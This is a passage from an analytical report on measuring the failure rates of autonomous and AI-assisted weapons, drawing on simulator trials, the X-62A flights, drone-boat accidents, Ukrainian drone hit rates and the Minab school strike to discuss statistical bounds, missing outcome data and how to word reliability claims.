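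If all 30 trials succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, so the result is consistent with both 1.37% and 7.8%. A system that failed on 7.8% of nominations would have about a 9% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, ruling out 7.8% takes 37 trials without a failure, and showing that the rate is no higher than 1.37% takes 218.

Testers can learn more from the same number of live trials by choosing scenes in which the simulator predicts many failures. If it predicts a 30% failure rate in scenes with decoys, 30 live trials of those scenes should produce about 9 failures, and anything from 4 to 14 would be compatible with the prediction. If the real rate were 60%, the trials would have about a 90% chance of exposing the error. Testers would need nearly 3,000 live trials to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate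 in routine scenes from 0.5% to 1%.

Live trials are therefore least able to check the routine rate, which affects most nominations. Intermediate quantities help here as well, because every routine trial yields a detection range and a response time, even when nothing fails.

### The Fort Campbell swarm, live and simulated

Few public studies compare a live military trial with a simulation of the same plan. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) does so for the swarm exercise at Fort Campbell in which Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload. It examines blockages, which occur when a drone cannot find a clear path, usually because another vehicle is in the way. A blocked drone hovers until it finds a route, and may run its battery down before doing anything useful.

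One study compared the first hour of a live shift on 16 November 2021 with 20 simulated runs of the same plan. At the start of the mission, the live drones had 31 new blockages. The simulated drones had 38 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4 between runs, so the live figure was well within the simulated range. The correlation between live and simulated results was 0.82 for the number of blockages over time and 0.996 for how long blockages lasted.

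Correlation is a weak test of a simulator because it measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. A simulator that produced twice as many blockages as the live trial in every minute would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

Most blockages ended within about 30 seconds, with 195 in the live shift and an average of 203 in the simulation. But another 46 live blockages lasted between 30 seconds and a minute, compared with an average of 17 in the simulation. The standard deviation between simulated runs was only 3.2, so the live figure was about nine standard deviations above the simulated average. The correlation is still close to 1 because the short blockages outnumber all the others.

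Brown and Adams also left the enemy and the human commander's orders out of the simulation. With no enemy to disable them, many simulated drones got stuck around a heavily defended building. The live shift had no blockages there because the defenders had disabled the real drones nearby. During that shift, the commander also gave orders such as nudging a blocked drone to a new height or cancelling its task. The comparison therefore tests how well the simulator reproduces traffic, not how well the commander and the swarm worked together.

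The researchers compared the simulation with a single live shift, which ran fairly smoothly. They could not use some other shifts because gusts of up to 29 miles an hour had disrupted operations or because a second team's vehicles were mixed into the logs. They chose this shift partly because its network had no outages. The results therefore provide little evidence of how accurate the simulator would be in high wind or with a failing network, when a swarm is most likely to have problems.

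Brown and Adams conclude that the simulator can help planners compare ways of reducing congestion, but that it would need to include a simulated enemy before anyone used it to predict mission outcomes. The first claim is reasonable, since a planner choosing between one launch wave and two doesn't need exact numbers. However, the ranking of options depends on whether planners measure blockages or total delay. In 800 simulated runs of the Fort Campbell site before the exercise, parking the drones only two metres apart produced the fewest blockages but some of the longest total delays, because drones stuck near the launch area never got far enough to be blocked again.

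Those 800 runs also assumed a nearly square launch area on a car park. On the day, most of the launch area was a strip of road six metres wide, close to power lines, so the runs would have simulated the wrong layout even with a perfectly accurate simulator.

### From simulated to flown dogfights

The best-known case of AI moving from a simulator to a real vehicle involves the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight run by DARPA. In December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI agents from four organisations flew the X-62A over several days, against simulated enemies and with simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong.

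The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say how large the differences were or whether they made the agents fly worse. The flights show that an agent from a simulator can control a real fighter, but outsiders cannot work out from them how much its failure rate changed.

In 2023 the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such test in the air. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This makes the record easier to interpret than if they had taken over often. But safety pilots intervene only to prevent danger, so they would not have switched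 off an agent that flew safely and lost every fight.

AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the programme made 21 test flights. If the flights were independent and none needed a takeover, the 95% upper bound on the share of flights that need one is about 13%. This bound is optimistic because engineers used the flights to learn and make changes, so the 21 flights did not all test the same software.

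The conditions were also much easier than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, lists what the X-62A lacks: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative enemies and missions other than air combat. Because the agent receives the other aircraft's exact position by data link, the trials don't test whether it can find that aircraft in cloud. The paper also describes testing on the X-62A as too costly and slow for the scale needed by the Air Force, which plans to have more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft.

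The Department of Defense recommends testing software on a series of stand-ins before the aircraft it is meant for. Testers can try the same software first in a simulation, then on a small drone, then on a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally on the intended aircraft. Each step exposes some of the simulator's errors at a lower cost than a crash of the intended aircraft would. The guidebook cautions that a stand-in may not behave like the real weapon, and that simplified vehicles can hide problems that arise only when all the parts work together.

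### Failures in live trials in 2025 and 2026

Several American tests of autonomous boats and drones went wrong in 2025. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, describes a July test off California in which one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a boat from another manufacturer hit the stalled boat, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea.

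An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. Both accidents are typical of situations that nobody simulates. A manufacturer can simulate its own boat very well and still leave out a tow rope or a rival's disabled boat in its path.

In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, shut down to idle during a Navy test, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post that retells the same newspaper story, adds that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats and that people spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise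 safely.

On those figures, over 40% of the boats failed. But if one fault stopped all of those boats, it would be more accurate to count one failure in one exercise than a dozen in 30. The two counts lead to very different forecasts. If failures are independent, a commander could expect about half of any fleet to keep going, whereas with a shared fault the whole fleet might work one day and stop the next.

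Idling is a sensible response to bad instructions, and a tester might score it as safe in a simulator with empty water. On a busy range, the idle boats were in danger of being hit by other vessels, as the boat off California was two months later. Whether stopping is safe depends on what else is moving nearby, so the simulation has to include that traffic.

Anduril's flying drones also had problems. The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two of its Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, adds that a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril responded by describing the wider context of development. This is a reasonable response, since a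 company that never crashes a prototype is probably not testing it hard enough.

*Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), an October report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes how heat and wind disrupted drones and servers during the 2026 Project Convergence, a US Army exercise in California. Simulators commonly include wind, but simulated desert heat does not warm a server in an air-conditioned laboratory. Testers can find this kind of fault only by running the whole system outdoors, including the computers on the ground.

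Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because journalists rarely count the tests in which nothing went wrong. Announcements such as DARPA's have the opposite bias, since they tend to follow successes. A useful public record would list every planned run, including those that testers cancelled because a vehicle would not start.

Small errors in a predicted failure rate matter more as orders grow. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a 2026 competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). If each drone flew once, a failure rate one percentage point higher than predicted would mean about 600 more failures.

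### Operators who have nothing to fear

*Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence department, discusses constructive combat simulations, in which the operators are software. It found that these simulations model the physical properties of autonomous machines, such as mobility, sensors and firepower, in great detail, but that the human element is "poorly represented".

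The review identifies five human attributes that affect how well a supervised system performs: trust in the machine, the value operators add when they step in, workload, how operators divide their attention, and learning. These influence one another. For example, an operator who sees the machine make a mistake trusts it less and so checks more nominations, which raises the workload and leaves less attention for the other drones.

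A simulation with a fixed catch rate misses how operators respond to changes in the machine's error rate. Suppose that error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. If operators still catch 80% of errors, wrong strikes double from 1% to 2% of nominations. If they notice the extra errors, become more suspicious and catch 88%, wrong strikes rise only to 1.2%. If they are too busy to check and catch only 70%, wrong strikes triple to 3%. These figures are invented, and a programmer would need evidence from real operators to choose a realistic catch rate.

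Wang and Kosowski rely on simulator experiments for much of their evidence about the five attributes, which do not include fear or exhaustion. Using a real person instead of a software operator solves one problem but leaves three others: participants in a simulator are in no danger and kill nobody, they know they are being tested, and they are usually rested.

Operators who know they are being tested are probably more careful, which would make the measured catch rate too high. In war, lack of sleep would tend to lower the actual rate further. The effect of danger is harder to predict. A frightened operator might check every image twice, or approve anything that resembles a threat, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. In signal detection terms, fear could change the operator's sensitivity (d′), their willingness to veto, or both, and testers cannot assume that these changes will cancel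 out.

Testers can reduce two of the differences. They can schedule some sessions at the end of a long field exercise, when operators are already tired, and compare their catch rates with those of rested operators. They can also tell operators that errors may appear at any time over several weeks of ordinary training, so that no single session feels like the test. Testers cannot ethically put people in mortal danger to measure their response times, so the effect of fear remains unmeasured.

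A live trial adds some real risk. As part of the X-62A programme, researchers at the University of Iowa flew Air Force test pilots in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses, to look for signs of whether the pilots trusted the AI. DARPA also held a trust trial in simulators in January 2023 and planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A. Testing in both simulators and aircraft is the right design for operators as well as machines. If the same people do similar tasks in both settings, their individual habits largely cancel out, and the remaining difference is a direct estimate of the simulator's error in reproducing their behaviour.

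For the drones, ten operators could each judge 60 nominations in the simulator and 60 on the range, with five operators starting on the range. An operator who takes 20 seconds per request in the simulator can handle 3 a minute. If responding took 11 seconds live instead of 8, a slower radio link added another 3 seconds, and nothing else changed, each request would take 26 seconds and the operator might handle only about 2.3 a minute.

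With ten drones, the average wait in the simple queue model would then grow from 40 seconds to nearly three minutes.

When testers cannot measure an effect, they can still report how much it would change the results. For example, if 5% of the machine's nominations are wrong and supervisors catch 60% of those errors instead of 80%, wrong strikes rise from 1% to 2% of nominations. A commander can plan more safely with that range than with a single figure from rested volunteers.

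### Mixing real and virtual vehicles

Testers can combine a few real vehicles with many virtual ones in one trial. An operator of ten drones might have three real ones flying over the range and seven virtual ones, all shown on the same screen. The operator then handles the workload of ten drones and a real radio link, while the test team launches only three. Virtual enemies can also fire at real drones without damaging them, and a real drone can dodge a virtual one without risking a collision.

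The method also makes decoy trials affordable. Testers can place real decoys on the range and let virtual drones supply routine nominations in between, so operators don't learn to expect a decoy every time.

Both OFFSET teams mixed real and virtual vehicles. In the mixed shifts that Brown and Adams describe, virtual drones never got stuck in traffic and never blocked the real ones. A swarm of 50 real and 50 virtual drones would therefore have had less congestion than one of 100 real drones, and its commander would have had fewer problems to solve. Trials that mix real and virtual drones can thus overstate how many drones one person can supervise.

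The level of detail can also change during a trial. Taranta and colleagues built a simulation that switches between coarse and fine models depending on the computing load, which lets a test include hundreds of vehicles. But if the simulation becomes coarser when the battle gets busy, it is least realistic when operators are under the most pressure, so testers should log the level of detail with each nomination.

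The Department of Defense notes that two widely used simulation programs, Unity and Unreal Engine, handle rotations in space differently, which makes it harder to link them to live vehicles. A small error could make a virtual tank appear to float beside a real road. Operators would soon learn to recognise virtual targets by such flaws and might take them less seriously than real ones.

Testers should report live and virtual nominations separately before combining them. If 360 of 1,200 nominations came from real drones, the combined failure rate is mostly a simulated rate. If operators catch 80% of errors from virtual drones and 65% from real ones, the average is accurate for neither kind of drone, and the 65% rate is the better guide to the next live trial.

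## What combat use reveals about reliability

Combat tests a weapon against a real enemy while its operators are in danger, but it rarely yields an accurate failure rate. After a strike behind enemy lines, an army may have only a few seconds of video to show what happened and no way to visit the site.

### Missing outcomes

In November 2015 American forces struck a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. The New York Times reported the case from a hidden Pentagon archive of the air war in the Middle East. Without the review, the military could have recorded the strike as a success.

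Armies know even less about vetoed targets, because nobody goes back to check them. In the invented drone example, the operator approves 922 of every thousand nominations and vetoes 78. If the army could inspect every strike and found 10 wrong ones, it still wouldn't know how many of the 78 vetoes had stopped errors. The machine error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none had, to 8.8%, if all had, and the operator's catch rate could be from 0% to 89%.

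Many attack drones also destroy their records on impact. The army keeps only what the drone transmitted beforehand, and jamming interrupts transmission. Records are therefore likely to be scarcest for jammed missions, in which the hypothetical drones fail eight times as often as in routine ones.

Units also choose what to report. A crew may face an inquiry if it admits to a wrong strike, but may get more drones if it films a burning tank. Official totals depend on what officials decide to include. For example, the Pentagon's count of civilians killed by American forces in 2025 leaves out everyone who died in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

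Finding failures also takes staff. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the team for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which ran the American side of the 2026 war with Iran, shrank from ten people to one. If the number of known wrong strikes fell after a cut like that, nobody could tell whether the military was making fewer wrong strikes or had stopped looking for them.

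### What 600 unassessed strikes do to the rate

Suppose an army makes 900 strikes, assesses 300 of them and finds that 6 were wrong (all invented figures). The failure rate among assessed strikes is 2%. The rate for all 900 depends on the other 600:

| Assumption about the 600 unassessed strikes | Wrong strikes among them | Rate for all 900 |
|---|---|---|
| None was wrong | 0 | 0.7% |
| They resemble the assessed ones | 12 | 2.0% |
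| They were wrong twice as often | 24 | 3.3% |
| One in ten was wrong | 60 | 7.3% |
| All were wrong | 600 | 67% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the 300 assessments alone cannot rule them out. The usual 95% interval for 6 failures in 300 trials, about 0.7% to 4.3%, doesn't rule them out either, because it accounts only for chance and assumes the assessed strikes are a random sample.

The strikes an army assesses are seldom representative of all its strikes. If it assesses only those it can film, most will be on open ground in clear weather, where mistakes are rarer, so a measured error rate of 2% would be too low. The same figure would be too high if the army assessed only strikes that drew complaints. Assessing more strikes of the same kind would not remove either bias.

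A small random sample would help far more. Suppose the army picks 60 of the 600 unassessed strikes at random, investigates all of them and finds 6 wrong. The best estimate is then 60 wrong strikes among the 600, which gives an overall rate of 7.3% when the assessed strikes are included. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 14%, which is narrow enough for a commander to use, whereas the range without the sample was 0.7–67%. This works only if investigators can reach the selected sites. If they skip the 20 most dangerous, the outcomes of those strikes remain unknown.

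### Hit rates of drones in Ukraine

Automated terminal guidance is the most common form of autonomy for small attack drones in Ukraine. The operator flies the drone towards a target and selects the target on the screen, and software then steers the drone the rest of the way. The drone can therefore still hit the target if it loses its radio link on the final approach, where jamming is usually strongest.

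Public claims about how well these systems work come mainly from manufacturers, soldiers and analysts who have interviewed them. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS put the success rate of drones with automated navigation at 70–80%, compared with 10–20% without it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. A developer has little reason to understate this figure, but Matviyuk gave no count of attempts.

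Two different hit rates for the same drone could both be right if one is measured per launch and the other per lock-on. In a hypothetical example, an army launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough for the software to lock on to a target, and 38 of those hit it. The hit rate is 76% per lock-on but 38% per launch. If the enemy then doubles its jamming and only 25 drones get close enough, 19 hits would still give 76% per lock-on, but the rate per launch would halve to 19%. A manufacturer's hit rate may therefore stay the same when jamming gets worse, if it is measured per lock-on. A commander deciding how many drones to send needs the rate per launch.

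Neither rate measures wrong strikes, because both count a drone that locks on to a tractor and destroys it as a hit. Losing the radio link also ends supervision, so an operator who notices a child beside the tractor a second after lock-on cannot call off the attack. The catch rate for errors that appear after that moment is zero, however careful the operator is.

Fibre-optic drones stay connected to their operator through a cable that they unroll behind them, so they send no signal that an enemy could jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. This change makes old figures hard to compare with new ones. If units send cabled drones into the worst jamming and keep radio drones for easier areas, the hit rate of radio drones will rise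 even if nobody has improved them.

Drones used in combat still depend heavily on human operators. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian forces and others, concludes that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". A Ukrainian news report, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), likewise describes AI as useful for navigating and recognising targets under jamming but not yet able to replace the operator entirely.

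Figures for defensive systems are more plentiful but no easier to interpret. In late September 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) gave that rate for Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Three days later, Ukraine's air force reported a record 84%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The figures may differ because the higher one counts drones "shot down or jammed", or because it covers a record day rather than a longer period. An interception rate also combines results from guns, missiles, interceptor drones and jamming, so it cannot show how often any one weapon and its operator failed.

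### An enemy who adapts

Engineers usually treat a failure rate as a property of a system in fixed conditions. In war, the enemy studies what works and deliberately changes the conditions. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range drone, went through a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness before its maker saw signs of recovery in mid-2026. A rate measured at the start of that decline would have misled planners who used it at the end.

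Russia has also adapted, and its guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) cites researchers who attribute this to modernised satellite equipment. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russian internal documents showed plans to spend heavily on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027; Zoria puts the sum at $12 billion. More drones arriving at once would increase every Ukrainian operator's workload, so the failure rate could rise even if the drones stayed the same.

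Averaging over a long period hides recent changes in reliability. Suppose a weapon fails on 2% of strikes for three months and on 8% in the fourth, after the enemy starts using better decoys. With equal numbers of strikes each month, the four-month average is 3.5%, less than half the current rate. A one-month figure would be more up to date but based on a quarter of the data, and an army has to choose between the two without knowing when the enemy will next change its methods.

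Reliability can change suddenly even when the enemy has not adapted. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that disruptions to Starlink, the commercial satellite network, threaten Ukraine's progress against jet drones. When many crews share one network, an outage can make them fail together, and months of good results are little help in estimating how often that will happen.

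### AI-supported targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and recommends targets to staff. It does not fire anything, so it is a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon, but its users can make the same two mistakes as the drone operator.

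*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and made about 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure the attention each target got, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long before. Nobody can work out the reviewers' workload without knowing how many there were and how much time they spent.

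The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are older than the war. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven has changed since then, and the figures measure how well it identified objects in images, not how many of its recommended targets were wrong.

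### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an investigation by the Associated Press (2026). The New York Times (2026) reached a similar conclusion from satellite images and verified videos, which show that a precision strike severely damaged the school around the time of attacks on a neighbouring naval base. Officials told the newspaper that an internal military investigation had also found the United States responsible.

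The number of deaths is less certain. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The American government has not directly accepted responsibility. An unnamed official quoted by Egypt Independent said that investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, and attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not publish the findings until after the midterm elections.

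The UN mission accused the United States of a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the charge as an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

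Even if the site was the intended point of impact, the people who chose it may not have meant to bomb a school. Unnamed sources blame outdated intelligence that described the site as part of the naval base. If they are right, the missile worked as designed and hit where it was aimed, so the strike would count as a success in a record of how often missiles hit their aim points.

Whether AI contributed is still in dispute:

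- Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was the probable cause.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. The article adds that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site it already knew.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision, but this was an opinion and not a finding.
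- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes flaws in the military's target databases and a missed note that identified the site as a school.

These accounts can be reconciled. Software could have recommended the site because an old database entry listed it as military, and staff could have approved it for the same reason. Under the scoring scheme for the drones, that would be a machine error followed by a missed correction, both caused by bad data. If people took the site from an old list without a software recommendation, there was no machine error. A log of what the software proposed and what the staff saw would show which happened, but none is public. The study of strike approvals that Shereshevsky describes found no automation bias, which is a reason not to assume that staff simply deferred to the machine, though it is only one study.

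The strike does not establish a failure rate either. One wrong strike in 13,000 gives a minimum of 0.008%, but the Pentagon has not published how many of the other strikes it assessed.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps. This might well have flagged the school, because it appeared in Iranian business listings. But a check that catches a known error may also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets a day, reviewers would have 50 more cases to examine daily and might start to dismiss the flags.

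### What a fielded system should send back

A drone in combat can't return everything that a simulator saves, so its designers have to decide what matters most and when to send it:

- Before impact, the drone should transmit the image on which it based its nomination, its software version and the quality of its radio link.
- The control station, which usually survives, should store every nomination with the operator's screen and actions, including nominations that the operator vetoed or let expire.
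- Afterwards, analysts should add the outcome, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and record how they chose that strike for assessment.

Analysts need to know how cases were selected so they can separate a random sample from cases that came to light through complaints or film. Someone outside the unit should draw the sample, and it should include vetoed targets, which another drone could watch for a few minutes. Crews also need to be able to report their own mistakes without being punished for it. Steckler recommends feedback that rewards candour. If crews currently hide their errors, such feedback would improve the data more than another sensor would.

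### Detecting drift

Analysts can spot changes in the machine's inputs and outputs before they know any outcomes. Suppose 10% of nominations in trials had a confidence below 0.6. Among 400 nominations in a week of combat, analysts would expect about 40 such cases, with a standard deviation of 6 if nominations are independent. If they found 70, something would almost certainly have changed. The change might only be in the weather, though, and a good decoy could produce wrong nominations with high confidence, which this check would miss.

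A change in the share of vetoes is also worth investigating. It could mean that the machine is making more errors or that operators have grown more suspicious or more tired.

Only assessed outcomes show directly that failures have increased. Factories use a cumulative sum chart to detect such increases quickly, and it would suit wrong strikes too. Suppose the accepted rate is 1% and the army wants an alarm if it reaches 3%. The score starts at zero and changes after each assessed strike:

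- a wrong strike adds ln(3%/1%), or 1.10;
- a correct strike subtracts about 0.02, from ln(97%/99%), but the score never falls below zero.

With the alarm threshold set at 3, three wrong strikes among 17 would trigger the alarm, as would four among 72. If the rate of wrong strikes tripled, the alarm would take somewhat under 200 assessed strikes on average. An army that assessed only a third of its strikes would make more than 500 before it noticed. The chart also depends on investigators choosing which strikes to assess in a consistent way. If they begin to concentrate on suspicious strikes, the chart will raise an alarm even though the weapon hasn't changed.

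### When to test again

The Pentagon's test manual already requires programme managers to set criteria for when new tests are needed. Useful criteria are specific and set before the first mission. For the drones, they could include a retrained recognition model, an alarm on the chart, a new kind of decoy, or use outside the tested limits. If testers validated the simulator for up to six drones in daylight, the first mission with seven drones or at night should lead to new trials.

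Software changes will often trigger such rules. Kane and Chaudhry call the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete for generative AI, which keeps changing after it enters service. They add that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release. A full set of operator trials could take longer, so testers would need a short standard set of scenes for every update and full trials for large changes.

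Grave harm to civilians is the most contested trigger for a pause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article by Brian Hudson, criticises the United States for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such harm. A pause can also lead to deaths, for example if it switches off a city's missile defences. An army could instead suspend only the kind of strike that caused the harm until tests are complete. After a strike like the one in Minab, that might mean suspending attacks on fixed sites whose records nobody has recently checked, while keeping missile defences running.

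### The case for trusting combat data anyway

Defenders of combat data can accept all these biases and still argue that combat is the only test against a real enemy. On a range, the people who play the enemy use tricks that the testers have thought of, and nobody is trying to kill the operator. A simulation would have shown the decline of the FP-1 only if its programmers had guessed what Russia would do. On this view, biased data on performance against a real enemy are more useful than precise data from a range or simulator.

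The case for using combat data is strongest for comparisons. If a unit installs new software on a randomly chosen half of its drones, and both halves fly the same missions in the same month, they face the same enemy. Many outcomes will be missing, but the difference between the two versions can still be informative if outcomes go missing equally often and for the same reasons. If the new version also has a better radio, analysts will learn of more of its failures, and it may look worse than the old one.

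The argument is weaker for rare and serious failures. An army would need thousands of properly assessed strikes to measure a small rate of attacks on civilians, and civilians would be harmed while it collected the data. It also can't plant errors in combat to measure how often operators catch them, since an operator who missed one might kill someone. Combat is more useful as a source of the current mix of scenes, the enemy's latest decoys and images of the machine's real mistakes, all of which simulators lack. Testers can put these into new trials within days and measure the failure rate there, where they know the ground truth and a missed error harms nobody.

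## Deciding whether a system is reliable enough to field

Combat data arrive only after an army has fielded a weapon, so officials have to base the first fielding decision on trials. They need to compare the failure rate measured in those trials with the highest rate they are willing to accept. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate, so someone has to choose one for each weapon.

Officials can then compare the limit with the range of failure rates that fit the trials. The invented log of 12 wrong strikes in 1,200 nominations gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.7%. The drones pass if the limit is 2%, because the whole interval lies below it, and fail if it is 0.4%. If the limit is 1%, the trials don't show whether the drones meet it, and officials have to pay for more trials, restrict the drones to easier conditions or knowingly accept the risk. As with the limits for a simulator,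 they should set this limit before they see the results.

### Wording a reliability claim

A measured rate applies to the task, operator load, conditions and software version in the trials, so a claim should state all four and give a confidence bound. For the drones, a good claim might read:

Twenty trained operators each supervised ten drones running recognition model 3.2 in simulated daylight searches for rocket launchers, without jamming or decoys. Of 1,200 nominations, 12 (1%) led to wrong strikes. The 95% upper bound on that rate was 1.8% after allowing for differences between operators. The operators also vetoed 4% of correct nominations.

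A misleading claim from the same trials would be "Tests show that the drones are 99% reliable under human control."

The 99% is a rate per nomination, but many readers would take it as the chance that a mission goes well. At 30 nominations per mission, about 26% of missions would include a wrong strike if errors were independent. The short claim also leaves out that the result depended on the operators, since 5% of the drones' nominations were wrong. A commander who read it might give each operator 14 drones. In the earlier load trial, operators with that many drones approved 32.5% of wrong nominations, which would raise wrong strikes from 1% to 1.6% of nominations.

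Even the bound in the good claim depends on the assumed correlation between decisions by the same operator. The bound is 1.8% for a correlation of 0.01 but about 3.4% for 0.1, so with a limit of 2% the drones would pass only at the lower correlation.

Claims about a single component are even harder to interpret. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a new recognition model could make fewer errors without preventing any wrong strikes, if operators were already catching the errors it fixed. The report recommends that programme offices work with testers and operators from an early stage to revise their measures.

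### Choosing a comparison

No weapon or crew is perfect, so a buyer who rejected every system with a known failure rate above zero would keep the current weapon, which may fail more often.

Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that reliability depends on the task and the user. He proposes comparing people who use conventional weapons with people who use autonomous ones, instead of comparing people with machines. In an invented comparison, the same crew works for the same number of hours with and without the drones:

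| | Crew alone | Crew with drones |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 400 | 922 |
| Targets destroyed | 392 | 912 |
| Wrong strikes | 8 | 10 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 2% | 1.1% |

The drones reduce the share of strikes that are wrong, but the crew makes more wrong strikes in total because it strikes more than twice as often. If the commander needs to destroy only 392 targets, the drones would reduce wrong strikes from eight to about four. If the crew keeps striking as long as the drones find targets, it may hit more people by mistake than before. Officials therefore need to know how the army would use the extra speed.

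The right baseline is the crew alone if the army would otherwise send that crew without drones, and artillery if it would otherwise shell the area. Drones that identify people less accurately than a careful soldier might still kill fewer civilians than artillery would.

In either case, testers should put both options through the same scenarios, against the same mock enemy and under the same scoring rule. The old weapon's combat record is a poor substitute for this testing because so many outcomes are missing from it. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of wrong strikes from a 2% rate, testers would need about 2,300 strikes with each option, even if the strikes were independent.

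### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with machines in simulated battle management, the work of assigning aircraft, weapons and other resources during a fight. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) test software that proposes plans to military staff but doesn't fire anything.

In the second experiment, in summer 2025, teams matched weapons to targets. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Not all of the software's options were workable. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

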